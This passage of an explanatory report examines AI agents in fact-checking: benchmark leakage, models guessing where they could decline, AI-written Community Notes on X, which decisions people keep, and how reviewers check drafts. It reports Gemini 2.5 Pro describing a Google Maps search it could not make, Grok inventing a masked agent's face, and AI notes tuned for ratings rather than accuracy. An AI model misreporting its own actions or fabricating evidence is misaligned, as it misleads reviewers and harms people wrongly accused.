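Finding an earlier fact-check is fine in daily work, since that is the purpose of claim matching, but it is nearly worthless as a test of investigation. When DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o's score reached 0.90. They conclude that access to the right information limits the models more than reasoning does. That may be so, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was almost always among those supplied. The models mostly had to identify it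 and copy the verdict. They could not do this for the new claims that make up most of Full Fact's work, because those claims have no earlier verdict.

Blocking fact-checking sites doesn't remove all leakage, because other pages also contain information that appeared after the claim. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that Covid-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts that made this claim in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, after the hypothesis began to attract serious attention. A system tested on this claim today can read the later debate, which wasn't available to a fact-checker in April 2020.

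The study measured this effect by working out when the evidence pages in two collections of claims were published. In one collection, AVeriTeC, allowing pages published after the claim raised accuracy by 6.3 points, to 84.4%. About half of that gain came from hindsight and the rest from having more pages. In the other collection, which contained few later pages, allowing them made almost no difference.

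A model's verdict may also reflect outcomes it learned in training. When Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in claims with placeholders, Qwen3-14B's recall on true claims fell from 42% to 13%. The model had rated "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" as certainly true, but it rated the version without names as certainly false. Some drop is natural because nobody can check a claim with the names missing, but the result changed in the opposite direction for an older model that couldn't have learned the outcomes.

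A newsroom can run a cleaner test than most researchers because it can give the agent a new claim on the day staff begin investigating it, before anyone has published an answer for the agent to find. It can save the agent's draft and compare it with the staff's verdict once they have finished.

### Guessing

AI systems are bad at judging when the evidence can't yet settle a claim. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in the second competition based on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

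The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a related tendency with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

A model can have a high guessing rate even when most of its answers are right. If it got 60 of 100 questions right and had a guessing rate of 60%, it would answer 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline 16. At a guessing rate of 5%, it would answer only two wrongly.

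The test measures what a model remembers, while an agent with a search engine can look things up. But when a search finds nothing, the agent must either leave a gap or fill it from memory. A low guessing rate is therefore a good reason to choose a model for this job, as long as the model also finds and reads evidence well. The team can also require a quoted passage for every factual sentence, which makes sentences written from memory easy to spot.

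### Eighty-two photos overnight

In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes having an agent check 82 new photos from X overnight. Some were real, some were fake, and some had the wrong caption. Caulfield went through all 82 checks and judged them far beyond what almost any person could do.

His published examples are impressive. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies on the shelf behind them and found that the publisher had scheduled the Xbox version for June 2005. Another picture showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent found the original, taken on a film set and published in 2023, in which Cena wore a T-shirt and a checked skirt. The paper in his hand, the truck's taillight and a white car were the same in both pictures.

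A reviewer could confirm either finding in a few minutes by opening the links, so both are good examples of what an agent can safely draft. But Caulfield chose them, and he had built the agent and tuned it on a couple of hundred other items.

The post gives the number of photos and says the agent worked unattended, but it doesn't give an error rate. There was no answer key, no second reviewer, and no fact-checker working on the same photos for comparison, and nobody looked for sources the agent had missed. Many of the checks also relied on older fact-checks, which is sensible but tells us little about how the agent would handle something new. Even if a thorough audit had found no errors, 82 items would be too few to rule out an error rate of nearly 4%, by Lijo's rule of thumb for audits.

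Caulfield still writes that the output "requires human validation". He expects every fact-checker to be supervising a process like this one by mid-2027. If so, reviewing drafts will take up much of their day. At ten minutes each, 82 drafts would take almost 14 hours.

### AI-written Community Notes

X already publishes AI-written checks on a large scale. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run programs that write Community Notes, and people decide by their ratings which notes appear under posts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on the system at X, set out the rules:

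- AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have asked about or questioned.
- A new writer has to pass an automatic test on its 50 latest notes. At least 95% need working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and a model estimates whether they address the claim without adding opinion.
- The daily quota depends on ratings. It rises to 50 notes when helpful verdicts exceed unhelpful ones by 10% of recent notes, and to the maximum of 500 at 20%.
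- Everyone on X sees a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful.

According to X's developer guide, a note can have at most 280 characters and must link to a source. The entry test checks whether the link opens, but not whether the page supports the note.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, found that the share of notes written by AI rose from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026. In June, according to Miller and colleagues, a single program run by X, the Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that people rated helpful. *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026) reports that it hadn't been clear before that X ran the program, and that its six accounts wrote 55% of all helpful notes in September. X had introduced Community Notes so that users rather than the company would decide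 what was misleading.

Most of what the program writes never appears. Over four weeks in June, the numbers were roughly these:

| Stage | Notes |
|---|---|
| Drafted | 240,000 |
| Submitted to raters | 40,000 |
| Rated helpful and shown | 3,600 |

The rest weren't necessarily wrong. According to DiResta, 88% of all notes, whether written by people or AI, are still waiting for enough ratings.

Raters seem to like AI notes at least as much as human ones. In Purnell's data, 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes were shown under the post. But the AI and human notes were on different posts, and the AI writers may have had easier ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. A smaller share of the AI notes appeared publicly (13% against 18%), but they usually arrived later and so collected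 fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Raters also credited them with better sources and more neutral language.

Deciding what to check is a separate skill from checking it, and the most distinctive fault of the AI notes was that they were unnecessary. Critical raters marked AI notes as "not needed" 37% of the time, compared with 26% for human notes, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

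None of these figures measures accuracy. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and they see a short text with a link, not the sources the search missed. X also trains one of its writing models on what people found helpful before, and other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject. This could make notes more persuasive without making them more accurate. In Li and Bakker's study, critical raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24% against 23%), so there is no sign that the better ratings came from fewer errors. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but that study came out in 2024, before AI could write notes. A similar study of AI notes would be more useful than further data on ratings.

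The rating system does stop some bad notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a note that dated an event to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", ignoring his second term. Raters voted against showing the note.

In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note falsely claiming that MSNBC's video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never got enough support to appear, but people who could see the draft shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. The AI writer eventually corrected itself. A draft that thousands of volunteers can see is already public, so a newsroom should keep its agent's drafts private until someone has checked them.

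### When a quick review is enough

A reviewer can quickly check a verdict that depends on evidence the agent found, but has to repeat the search if the verdict depends on the agent having found none.

| Draft verdict | What it depends on | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| The photo is from 2011 | An identical, dated copy | Opens the copy and compares |
| The minister gave the wrong figure | An official table | Checks the number, year and definition |
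| The speech doesn't contain this quotation | The complete recording or transcript | Searches that one document |
| Five outlets confirm the attack | Several reports | Traces each one to its origin |
| No hospital reported any injuries | A search that found nothing | Repeats the search |
| Unproven | A search that found too little | Repeats the search |

The third row also involves an absence, but the reviewer only has to look in one place. Nobody can search every hospital's announcements on the open web that way.

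Even a verdict in the first two rows needs more than a quick look if the source could be out of date, if other good sources might contradict it, or if the verdict accuses someone. Verdicts of "true" need a new search more often than verdicts of "false". One old copy is enough to prove that a photo isn't new, but one document that supports a politician's claim doesn't prove the claim true, because a later version may have corrected the figure.

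This limits how much time an agent saves. Suppose a search takes a person an hour and reviewing the links in an agent's draft takes five minutes. The agent saves 55 minutes per claim if that review is always enough, but an average of 25 minutes if half the drafts also need a full search. Teams can save more time by giving agents the claims that one document or one earlier copy is likely to settle.

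A reviewer repeating the agent's search should use the local language, check sources the agent never opened, and phone a local source, rather than type the same words into the same search engine. If the agent drafts a verdict that there was no attack because no local outlet reported one, calling the hospital is more useful than another hour online, because the town may have lost its internet connection.

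## Which decisions people should keep, and why

Even if the agent's draft on the 40-second video is right about everything, including the street, the date, the cause of the smoke and who the shouting man is, the team still has to decide whether to print his name. More evidence won't settle that. Fact-checkers want people to make such decisions, and their guidelines call for it, but the reasons apply more strongly to some decisions than to others.

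The IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets out what member organisations promise their readers, and independent assessors judge applicants against 31 criteria. The Berkeley Protocol sets standards for investigators whose findings may end up in court. The IFCN's commitments don't mention AI, but several limit what an organisation can delegate.

### Seven decisions

The first decision people should keep is what to investigate. IFCN members have to choose claims mainly by their reach and importance, avoid concentrating unduly on one side, and publish an explanation of how they choose. Software can count views, but it can't measure importance in the same way. A post promoting a fake cancer cure that 5,000 people have seen may matter more than a post misquoting a minister that 500,000 have seen.

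Someone also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accuse a person. The IFCN requires more than one named source for each key element of a claim, unless only one is relevant, and wants members to set out the evidence on both sides. OHCHR tells investigators to develop several hypotheses without favouring any. Neither document specifies how sure a team must be before it names a culprit. The required certainty depends on how much worse it is to accuse an innocent person than to let a guilty one go unnamed.

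Editors can agree on the facts and still disagree about how to rate a claim that is literally true but misleading. In an invented case, a minister says that violent crime fell by 10% last year. The police recorded 100,000 violent offences in the year the government took office, 150,000 the year before last and 135,000 last year. The minister is right, but violent crime is still 35% higher than when the government came in. One editor rates the claim "true" and adds the context. Another rates it "misleading", because listeners will think crime has fallen under this government. They disagree about how far a speaker is responsible for what listeners infer.

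The decision whether to identify or locate a private person can do the most damage. After an immigration agent killed a woman in Minneapolis in January 2026, people on X asked Grok to remove the agent's mask from pictures, according to PolitiFact. Grok invented the part of the face that the mask covered. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent involved in shooting* (2026) reports that the picture spread along with a name of unclear origin. People then targeted at least two men with that name who had nothing to do with the shooting, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

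A correct identification can also do harm. OHCHR warns of the "mosaic effect", in which someone identifies an anonymous person by combining harmless details from several sources. AI agents are very good at this. Asked only who first posted a video, an agent might return the person's employer, street and children's school. Privacy International lists covert surveillance and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details) among the immediate risks of AI that can locate ordinary photographs. A person should therefore approve such a search before the agent starts, since the team can't unlearn the result. OHCHR says investigators should collect information only if this is justified, necessary and proportionate. Bellingcat's *Principles for Data Collection* (2020) adds practical questions, including what happens to people if the information is wrong and whether the team can notify them before publication.

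Witnesses and the accused need careful treatment even when the team never names them. OHCHR asks investigators to have safeguards for both, and not to show the full extent of suffering unless they need to. Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) describes how the group used pictures of executed Armenian soldiers in 2020 but covered the bodies so that readers could see only where they lay. It also quotes a researcher who still wonders whether it was ethical to compile a list of Russian soldiers possibly involved in war crimes, because many of them probably had little choice about going to war.

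People can still disagree about whether to publish after a team has done its research. Later in January 2026, two masked federal agents shot and killed a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. Their agency refused to name them, and ProPublica identified both from government records. Its editors argued that secrecy after a public shooting deprives people of a basic means of holding officers to account. The Department of Homeland Security replied that publishing the names put the agents and their families at serious risk, according to FOX 9's *Alex Pretti shooting*. *Fine Line Between Public Right to Know and Doxxing*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, raised the same worry and noted that ProPublica had even interviewed one agent's ex-wife. Both objections apply even if ProPublica identified the right men. After the earlier shooting, Poynter (2026) had advised that naming an officer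 who kills someone on duty is standard practice once a journalist has verified the name.

The last decision people should keep is when to correct a mistake. The IFCN requires open corrections when someone provides credible evidence of a mistake, and wants members to try to reach the people who saw the original. OHCHR says investigators should also report an error to anyone who can reduce the resulting harm. If a check wrongly placed a man at the scene of an attack, that might mean phoning his employer or the police as well as editing the page.

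### Whether AI makes too many mistakes

The most common argument for keeping a decision with people is that AI makes too many errors. This is a good reason not to delegate some tasks today, but it no longer applies to a task once AI and its reviewer together make fewer errors than a person would. AI has improved rapidly at geolocation, so current error rates are a poor basis for a permanent rule.

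Teams have to decide what to delegate task by task, based on tests with the kind of case the AI would handle. A low error rate on a thousand claims about inflation is little evidence of how often a model would wrongly accuse someone of murder. Most published tests of AI verdicts used older models or claims with answers already online, so they can't show whether delegating verdicts is safe.

Some errors will persist however good the models get, because the source image lacks the necessary information. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details, so the result can be clear but useless for identifying anyone. A better model would give the masked agent a more convincing face, which would make the mistake harder to spot.

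### Who answers for a mistake

A person has to answer for a published check to readers who ask how the team reached its conclusion, to a court, and to anyone accused in it. A model can't take that responsibility, because nobody can sue it or cross-examine it. Better models don't weaken this argument, but it is less clear what the responsibility requires of the person who signs off on the check.

People accused in a draft can sue an editor who approved it without understanding it, but that editor can't give them a reason for the accusation, and formal standards increasingly require one. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. European Commission guidelines (2026) say that automated checks, spell-checking and "cursory editorial approval" don't count as review. The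 reviewer must have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that the rules have applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These rules determine only whether a text needs a label, so an organisation may publish an unreviewed AI verdict as long as it labels it. News organisations that sign the EU's accompanying code of practice can also rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. A team that uses AI to adapt finished articles for other platforms should therefore have the editor approve each adapted version.

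OHCHR warns that anyone who collects or handles online material could have to testify about their methods. It requires that users understand any automated process, and that either they or the developers can explain it in court. The company behind a commercial chatbot is unlikely to send an engineer to explain a single answer about a photograph, so the investigator would probably have to explain it.

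An editor who relies on AI has to understand the evidence, though not how the model works. Editors already sign off on things they don't fully understand, such as an explosives expert's view of a crater, but the expert can defend that view in person and has a reputation to lose. With AI, the editor has no such colleague to call on. A practical test is whether the editor could explain the finding to the person it accuses without mentioning the AI. An editor could do this after comparing a street with satellite images, but not with only a detector's score.

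Sorrentino and colleagues describe how sign-off can become a formality. When an AI explains its choices well, journalists feel they have validated a text that they only found reasonable, an effect the review calls a "moral buffer". Managers can then point to the human in the loop even if the workflow leaves no time for real oversight. The review interprets other people's research and doesn't measure how often this happens, but an editor who approves 82 overnight drafts at a minute each is responsible for all of them without having had time to make many real decisions about them.

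### Where reasonable people differ

Choosing claims and rating them involves values, as the two editors with the minister's crime figures show. Professional rules on disguise also differ. Koenig, in *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes*, notes that journalists often may not disguise who they are online, while human rights researchers may use false personas to protect themselves and others. Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* accepts that its researchers sometimes have to disguise themselves to expose wrongdoing. A model that gave everyone the same default answer about disguise would therefore be wrong for some users.

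However, the values argument doesn't require people to rate every claim themselves. A survey could show what listeners take the minister's sentence to mean, and an organisation could then adopt a rule, such as rating a claim "misleading" if most listeners draw a false conclusion from it. An AI could apply that rule to hundreds of claims. People would still make the value judgement when they adopted the rule, and they would have to revise the rule when it didn't fit a case.

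AI may even help people follow their own values. The IFCN requires fact-checkers to apply the same standard to equivalent claims, whoever makes them, but editors can't easily tell whether they do. A team could have a model rate each draft twice, once with the politician's party swapped, and look into any difference. The model could also search the archive for similar claims by the other side. A model trained on a biased archive will be biased too, but a list of inconsistent ratings still gives editors specific cases to argue about.

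### A few companies' models

The independence argument is that relying on AI can make fact-checkers dependent on the companies that supply it. Sorrentino and colleagues point out that leading models cost so much to build that a few companies control them. Publishers find it difficult to challenge companies they depend on. Small newsrooms have the least power to negotiate, and most fact-checking organisations are small. If they all use the same two or three models to rank claims and find evidence, those companies' choices affect which claims get checked, and with what evidence, in dozens of countries.

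Parts of the IFCN's code apply when fact-checkers use a company's AI model to check claims about that company, although the code was not designed for this. Under the code, funders must have no influence over a member's conclusions, and members must disclose commercial relationships that readers might reasonably think affected a check. Free access to a company's model is arguably a form of funding. A team that uses Gemini to check a claim about Google should at least tell its readers.

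Keeping the final decision with an editor does little to solve the problem, because the editor never sees the claims that the model ranked too low. Using models from different companies and running an open model for some tasks would help more. The dependence isn't entirely new, since investigators have long relied on Google to find things. OHCHR already recommends using several search engines and browsers because their algorithms affect the results.

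### What it costs to keep a decision

People make the same kinds of mistakes they fear from AI. Koenig recalls that, in 2013, amateur investigators on Reddit wrongly identified a missing man as one of the Boston Marathon bombers, which caused his family great distress. People also spread the wrong name alongside the face Grok invented. Political bias is common too. Bozkurt and colleagues cite research showing that politically motivated users are more likely to flag posts, and OHCHR reminds investigators that some of their biases are subconscious.

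Claims that nobody has time to check also do harm. One of Bozkurt and colleagues' interviewees said that fact-checkers already struggle with "the volume and pace of false information". Suppose 100 claims need checking today. The staff can check ten of them and get 2% wrong, which leaves 90 claims unchecked and produces an average of 0.2 wrong verdicts. An AI working alone checks all 100 and gets 5% wrong. On average, it produces 4.8 more wrong verdicts but leaves 90 fewer claims unchecked, so it does less harm unless a wrong verdict is more than about 19 times as bad as no verdict.

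A wrong verdict on a mislabelled old flood photo is probably not 19 times as bad, while one on an accusation of murder is likely to be far worse than that. An organisation that reviews both equally will leave many flood photos unchecked without making its verdicts on accusations any safer. It would do better to spend its staff's time on the few claims that could seriously hurt someone. Bozkurt and colleagues' interviewees take roughly this view, reserving high-stakes claims for professionals.

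Put together, the arguments support keeping a part of each decision:

| Decision | What AI can do | What a person should keep |
|---|---|---|
| What to investigate | Collect, group and rank claims | The criteria, and the choice among leading claims |
| Whether evidence supports an accusation | Assemble it and argue the other side | The standard of proof and the finding |
| How to rate a true but misleading claim | Find similar cases and inconsistencies | The rule, and cases it doesn't fit |
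| Whether to identify or locate a private person | Nothing until a person approves the search | Whether to search, and what to do with the result |
| How to treat witnesses and the accused | Blur faces, draft questions | Contact, consent and hearing their side |
| Whether to publish | List who could be harmed, and how | The decision |
| When to correct | Spot new evidence and find copies of the error | Whether the verdict changes, and whom to tell |

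The main reasons for the right-hand column are accountability and values, which would apply even if AI were accurate. Accuracy still matters in the middle column, and a team should expect to add to that column as models improve.

### A convoy filmed from a window

Bellingcat combines several dilemmas its researchers have faced into one scenario, in which a civilian in occupied Ukraine films a Russian military convoy from their flat and the video appears online. If researchers have confirmed that the video is genuine, the date is right, and the view fits only one flat, publishing the full location would let readers check the finding, which matters when false claims about footage from Ukraine are rampant. But it could also lead the occupiers to the person who filmed the video.

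Koenig suggests asking first what the law allows, then what the investigator's professional code says, and then weighing safety, accuracy and dignity. The IFCN's code gives part of the answer. Members have to provide enough detail for readers to replicate a check, except where that would endanger a source, and then they provide as much as is compatible with the source's safety. The team still has to decide how much that is:

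| What the team publishes | What readers can check | Danger to the person who filmed |
|---|---|---|
| Video and exact location | Everything | Points to the flat |
| Video and name of the town | Most of it, with some work | Others can find the flat from the same frames |
| Still cropped to the convoy, and the region | Little | Lower, if nothing in the crop gives the view away |
| Written finding that a second organisation has confirmed | Only that two teams agree | Lower still |
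| Nothing | Nothing | Whatever the original post has already caused |

Leaving out the coordinates protects the person less than it used to, because AI has made it easier for others to work out the location from the video. If the video has already spread widely, publishing adds less danger because the occupiers may have seen it, but confirming that it is genuine could still make them look harder for the person. A message from a foreign investigator asking for consent might endanger the person as much as the video does.

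To reduce the risk, the team can run an AI model on its own computer to list the details that reveal the window, then ask it to identify the location shown in the cropped still. If the model finds the street, the crop shows too much. The still may be unsafe even if the model fails, since a soldier stationed in the town knows the buildings.

The decision also depends on how much the convoy matters. One editor might publish the cropped still if it shows that a particular unit was near the site of a massacre, while another might refuse to publish any image while the town is occupied. They could agree on the level of danger and still disagree about how much of it to impose on a stranger for the public's benefit. If the team has no safe way to ask that person, the written finding seems most defensible. The team can keep the full geolocation in a secure file in case a court needs it.

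Bellingcat takes such cases to an ethics committee of its own staff, which discusses the possible outcomes until it reaches a consensus, then logs the decision as a precedent. The log should include the reasons for each decision, so that the next editor, or an AI searching the log for the editor, can tell whether a new case is really similar.

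## How to check the AI's work

An editor who makes the final decision to publish can still miss an AI's mistakes. During Norway's 2025 parliamentary election, a journalist used generative AI to help make a quiz that matched voters with parties. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) reports that the quiz ended up with "four or five errors", which she blamed mainly on not having checked it properly. She also missed that an AI-written question used a loaded phrase favoured by right-wing politicians. The newsroom wanted its more experienced political journalists for other tasks, so it had given the job to someone less likely to spot the slant.

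*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 100 published newspaper articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. It found at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human-written. The comparison doesn't show how closely anyone had read the articles before publication.

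How much it helps to have a person in the process depends on what that person looks at and in what order, so including one is not a safeguard by itself.

### When the AI is wrong

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when checking it yourself would have shown it to be wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on over-reliance in fact-checking. The experiment used GPT-3.5, so its error rates are out of date, but its design is still useful. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 difficult claims. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from such passages. ChatGPT was correct on 78% of the claims.

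| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and passages | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanations (74%) as with the passages (73%), and reading an explanation took one minute instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were less accurate than people who had no help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they probably didn't notice anything odd. Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but people were still no more accurate than with the passages.

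This problem would remain even with a more accurate model. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people reacted to it as they did in 2023, readers of explanations would judge 84% of claims correctly and readers of passages 78%. Explanations would then be the better choice on average, but people reading the explanations would still miss about two-thirds of the AI's errors.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment with political headlines. The AI recognised 90% of the false headlines, but seeing its verdicts didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, while seeing fact-checks written by people did. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less.

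The AI in that experiment labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. A recent successor, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), used a much better one. In it, 705 US adults discussed headlines with chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. The chatbots recognised between 80% and 91% of the true headlines, depending on the version. People's trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when the chatbot was right about it, and fell by about one point when it was wrong. Trust in a false headline fell by about 0.8 points after a right verdict and rose by roughly 0.3 to 0.45 after a wrong one. Wrong verdicts misled people even though they could ask the chatbot as many questions as they liked.

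How convincing or helpful an answer seems is a poor guide to its accuracy. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which a model was told to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. People rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory.

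### Evidence within reach

The information shown next to the AI's verdict makes some difference to reviewers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 lay people eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its certainty score and two evidence documents that opened with a click. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

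Two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind links to other sites, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the passage on the same screen as the verdict is therefore an easy improvement. Only 55% to 57% of participants who got a written explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who got none. The explanations didn't significantly change how often people followed the AI, so opening less of the evidence may have done little harm in this case. It would matter more if a draft's explanation sounded right but didn't match its source.

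*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people checking AI answers about a document worked faster with either an AI explanation or a few retrieved passages than with the whole PDF, but the explanations made them worse at spotting wrong answers. Passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the full document seemed better for complex ones. A Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues similarly found that showing raters evidence without a verdict helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

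All of the experiments with a stated number of participants used lay people, mostly recruited online, and there is little evidence about professionals. In one study, written explanations helped lay people recognise false information but didn't help journalists. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two professional journalists used AI to turn articles into short videos. The AI introduced four of the six major errors in their work, and the journalists caught none of those four before filming. When asked about a strange phrase in the script, one replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

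Two journalists are too few to establish a rate. Fact-checkers who verify things all day may well be harder to fool, but a team can't assume this, and it can measure its own reviewers fairly easily.

### What fact-checkers ask for

In *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), ten fact-checking professionals from five continents described what an AI's explanation would need to contain for them to use it. Most of all, they wanted to be able to repeat the work. Their own articles tell readers which database to open and which page to turn to, so a tool that gives only arguments for its verdict is of little use to them. *From Trust to Truth* (2025) reports the same demand from German media organisations, which have to explain where a finding came from when the public asks.

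The ten also wanted explanations to point to something specific, such as the second of audio or the video frame where the tool found signs of manipulation. They found bare percentages of little use. A Polish director asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" A colleague wanted to know the reason for the doubt instead, such as that the key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers. An American trainer wanted to know which posts the tool had searched, from which months, and with which keywords.

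The trainer's request for a record of the searches is probably the most valuable of these, because such a record is one of the few things that can reveal an omission. A reviewer who sees that the agent searched only in English can then search in other languages. The record should come from the software's log, because a model can invent an account of what it did, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it described a Google Maps search it had no means of making.

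### How people check in practice

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking AI output, 75% said they did it at least sometimes, but only 25% mentioned comparing the output with another source. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The researchers point out that checking only in those cases misses every error that looks plausible.

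People who check an AI's answer may choose a poor way to do it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet over-reliance persisted, and some people checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Still, checking seems to be a good habit. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) introduced a questionnaire on how people evaluate AI output, including whether they verify it. People with higher scores judged a chatbot's claims more accurately, but this correlation doesn't prove that teaching people to verify would make them more accurate.

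People also differ in when they consult the AI. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) observed 22 lay people checking statistical claims against a dataset. Some asked the AI first and then confirmed its answer by hand, some started by hand, and some did both side by side. Participants checked the AI's conclusions mainly by charting the data, which is a good check because the chart comes from the numbers and not from the AI's text. Their trust in the AI grew when several tools agreed, although agreement is only weak evidence if the tools share a model or a source.

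How much of a job people hand to AI at once also affects how long checking takes. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 professionals doing tasks such as data analysis, writing and design. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who had AI do the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to verify and repair the result.

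These figures are tentative because only about a quarter of the 48 people used AI at all. Three-quarters of those used it for single steps, so the slowdown was apparently measured in about three people. They also tended to have less expertise, and today's agents make fewer mistakes. The mechanism is still plausible, because a finished verdict has to be broken into parts before anyone can check it. An investigator who asks only for a dated earlier upload can check that result before anything else depends on it.

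### Reviewing one draft

The evidence supports a fairly simple routine for each item that a person reviews:

1. **Write down a view before seeing the AI's verdict.** For a new claim this can take a minute. The reviewer notes what they think so far, what evidence would settle the matter and where it ought to be. If the draft then doesn't mention the hospital or the local council, they are more likely to notice.
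2. **Open the decisive source.** This is the one that would change the verdict if it turned out to be wrong. A draft with twelve links usually has one or two of these. If the verdict depends on the AI having found nothing, there is no source to open and the reviewer has to search.
3. **Compare the sentence with the source.** The names, number, date and place have to match, and so does the strength of the claim. "Police are investigating" doesn't support "police confirmed".
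4. **Record what was checked and what wasn't.** The next person can then see which parts of the finding rest on the AI alone.

Psychologists measure reliance on AI by comparing people's answers before and after they see its advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) did this with predictions. A newsroom can do the same if it keeps each reviewer's first and final answers. If a reviewer changed their mind towards the AI 40 times last month and the AI was wrong in ten of those cases, the team has a problem it couldn't have found from the final verdicts alone.

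An invented record for the forty-second video could look like this:

| Entry | What the reviewer wrote |
|---|---|
| View before reading the draft | Probably old footage; an earlier upload would settle it |
| AI's verdict | False: the video dates from March 2024 |
| Decisive source | Upload of 14 March 2024, opened and saved |
| Does it support the sentence? | Only partly: it matches the first 31 seconds, but the last nine aren't in it |
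| Not checked | Where the last nine seconds come from |
| Decision | Hold the draft and search for the last nine seconds |

A reviewer who opened the link only long enough to recognise the rooftops would have approved the draft, even though the last nine seconds of footage might be new.

The New York Times gave its reporters similar instructions for an AI agent that searches the Epstein files. According to *Epstein Files Engine* (2026), reporters were told to treat the agent's reports as fallible, verify findings against the cited documents and add original reporting. They were also told not to trust its statistical claims at all. More than 100 journalists asked it 4,500 questions in about four months, and at least 20 of its reports contributed to published articles. These figures show that reporters found the tool useful, but they don't measure how many of its errors the reporters caught.

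### Testing on past cases

As well as reviewing individual items, a team needs to measure the AI's error rate on a task to decide whether it can delegate that task at all. The best place to start is its own archive. It could run the AI on 100 videos that staff have already geolocated, or on a week of broadcasts in which they marked every claim worth checking. The set should include awkward cases, such as true claims, poor recordings and languages with few speakers. If the AI can search the web, the team has to leave out cases whose answers are already online.

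Some of the archive's answers will be wrong. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts who verified claims agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

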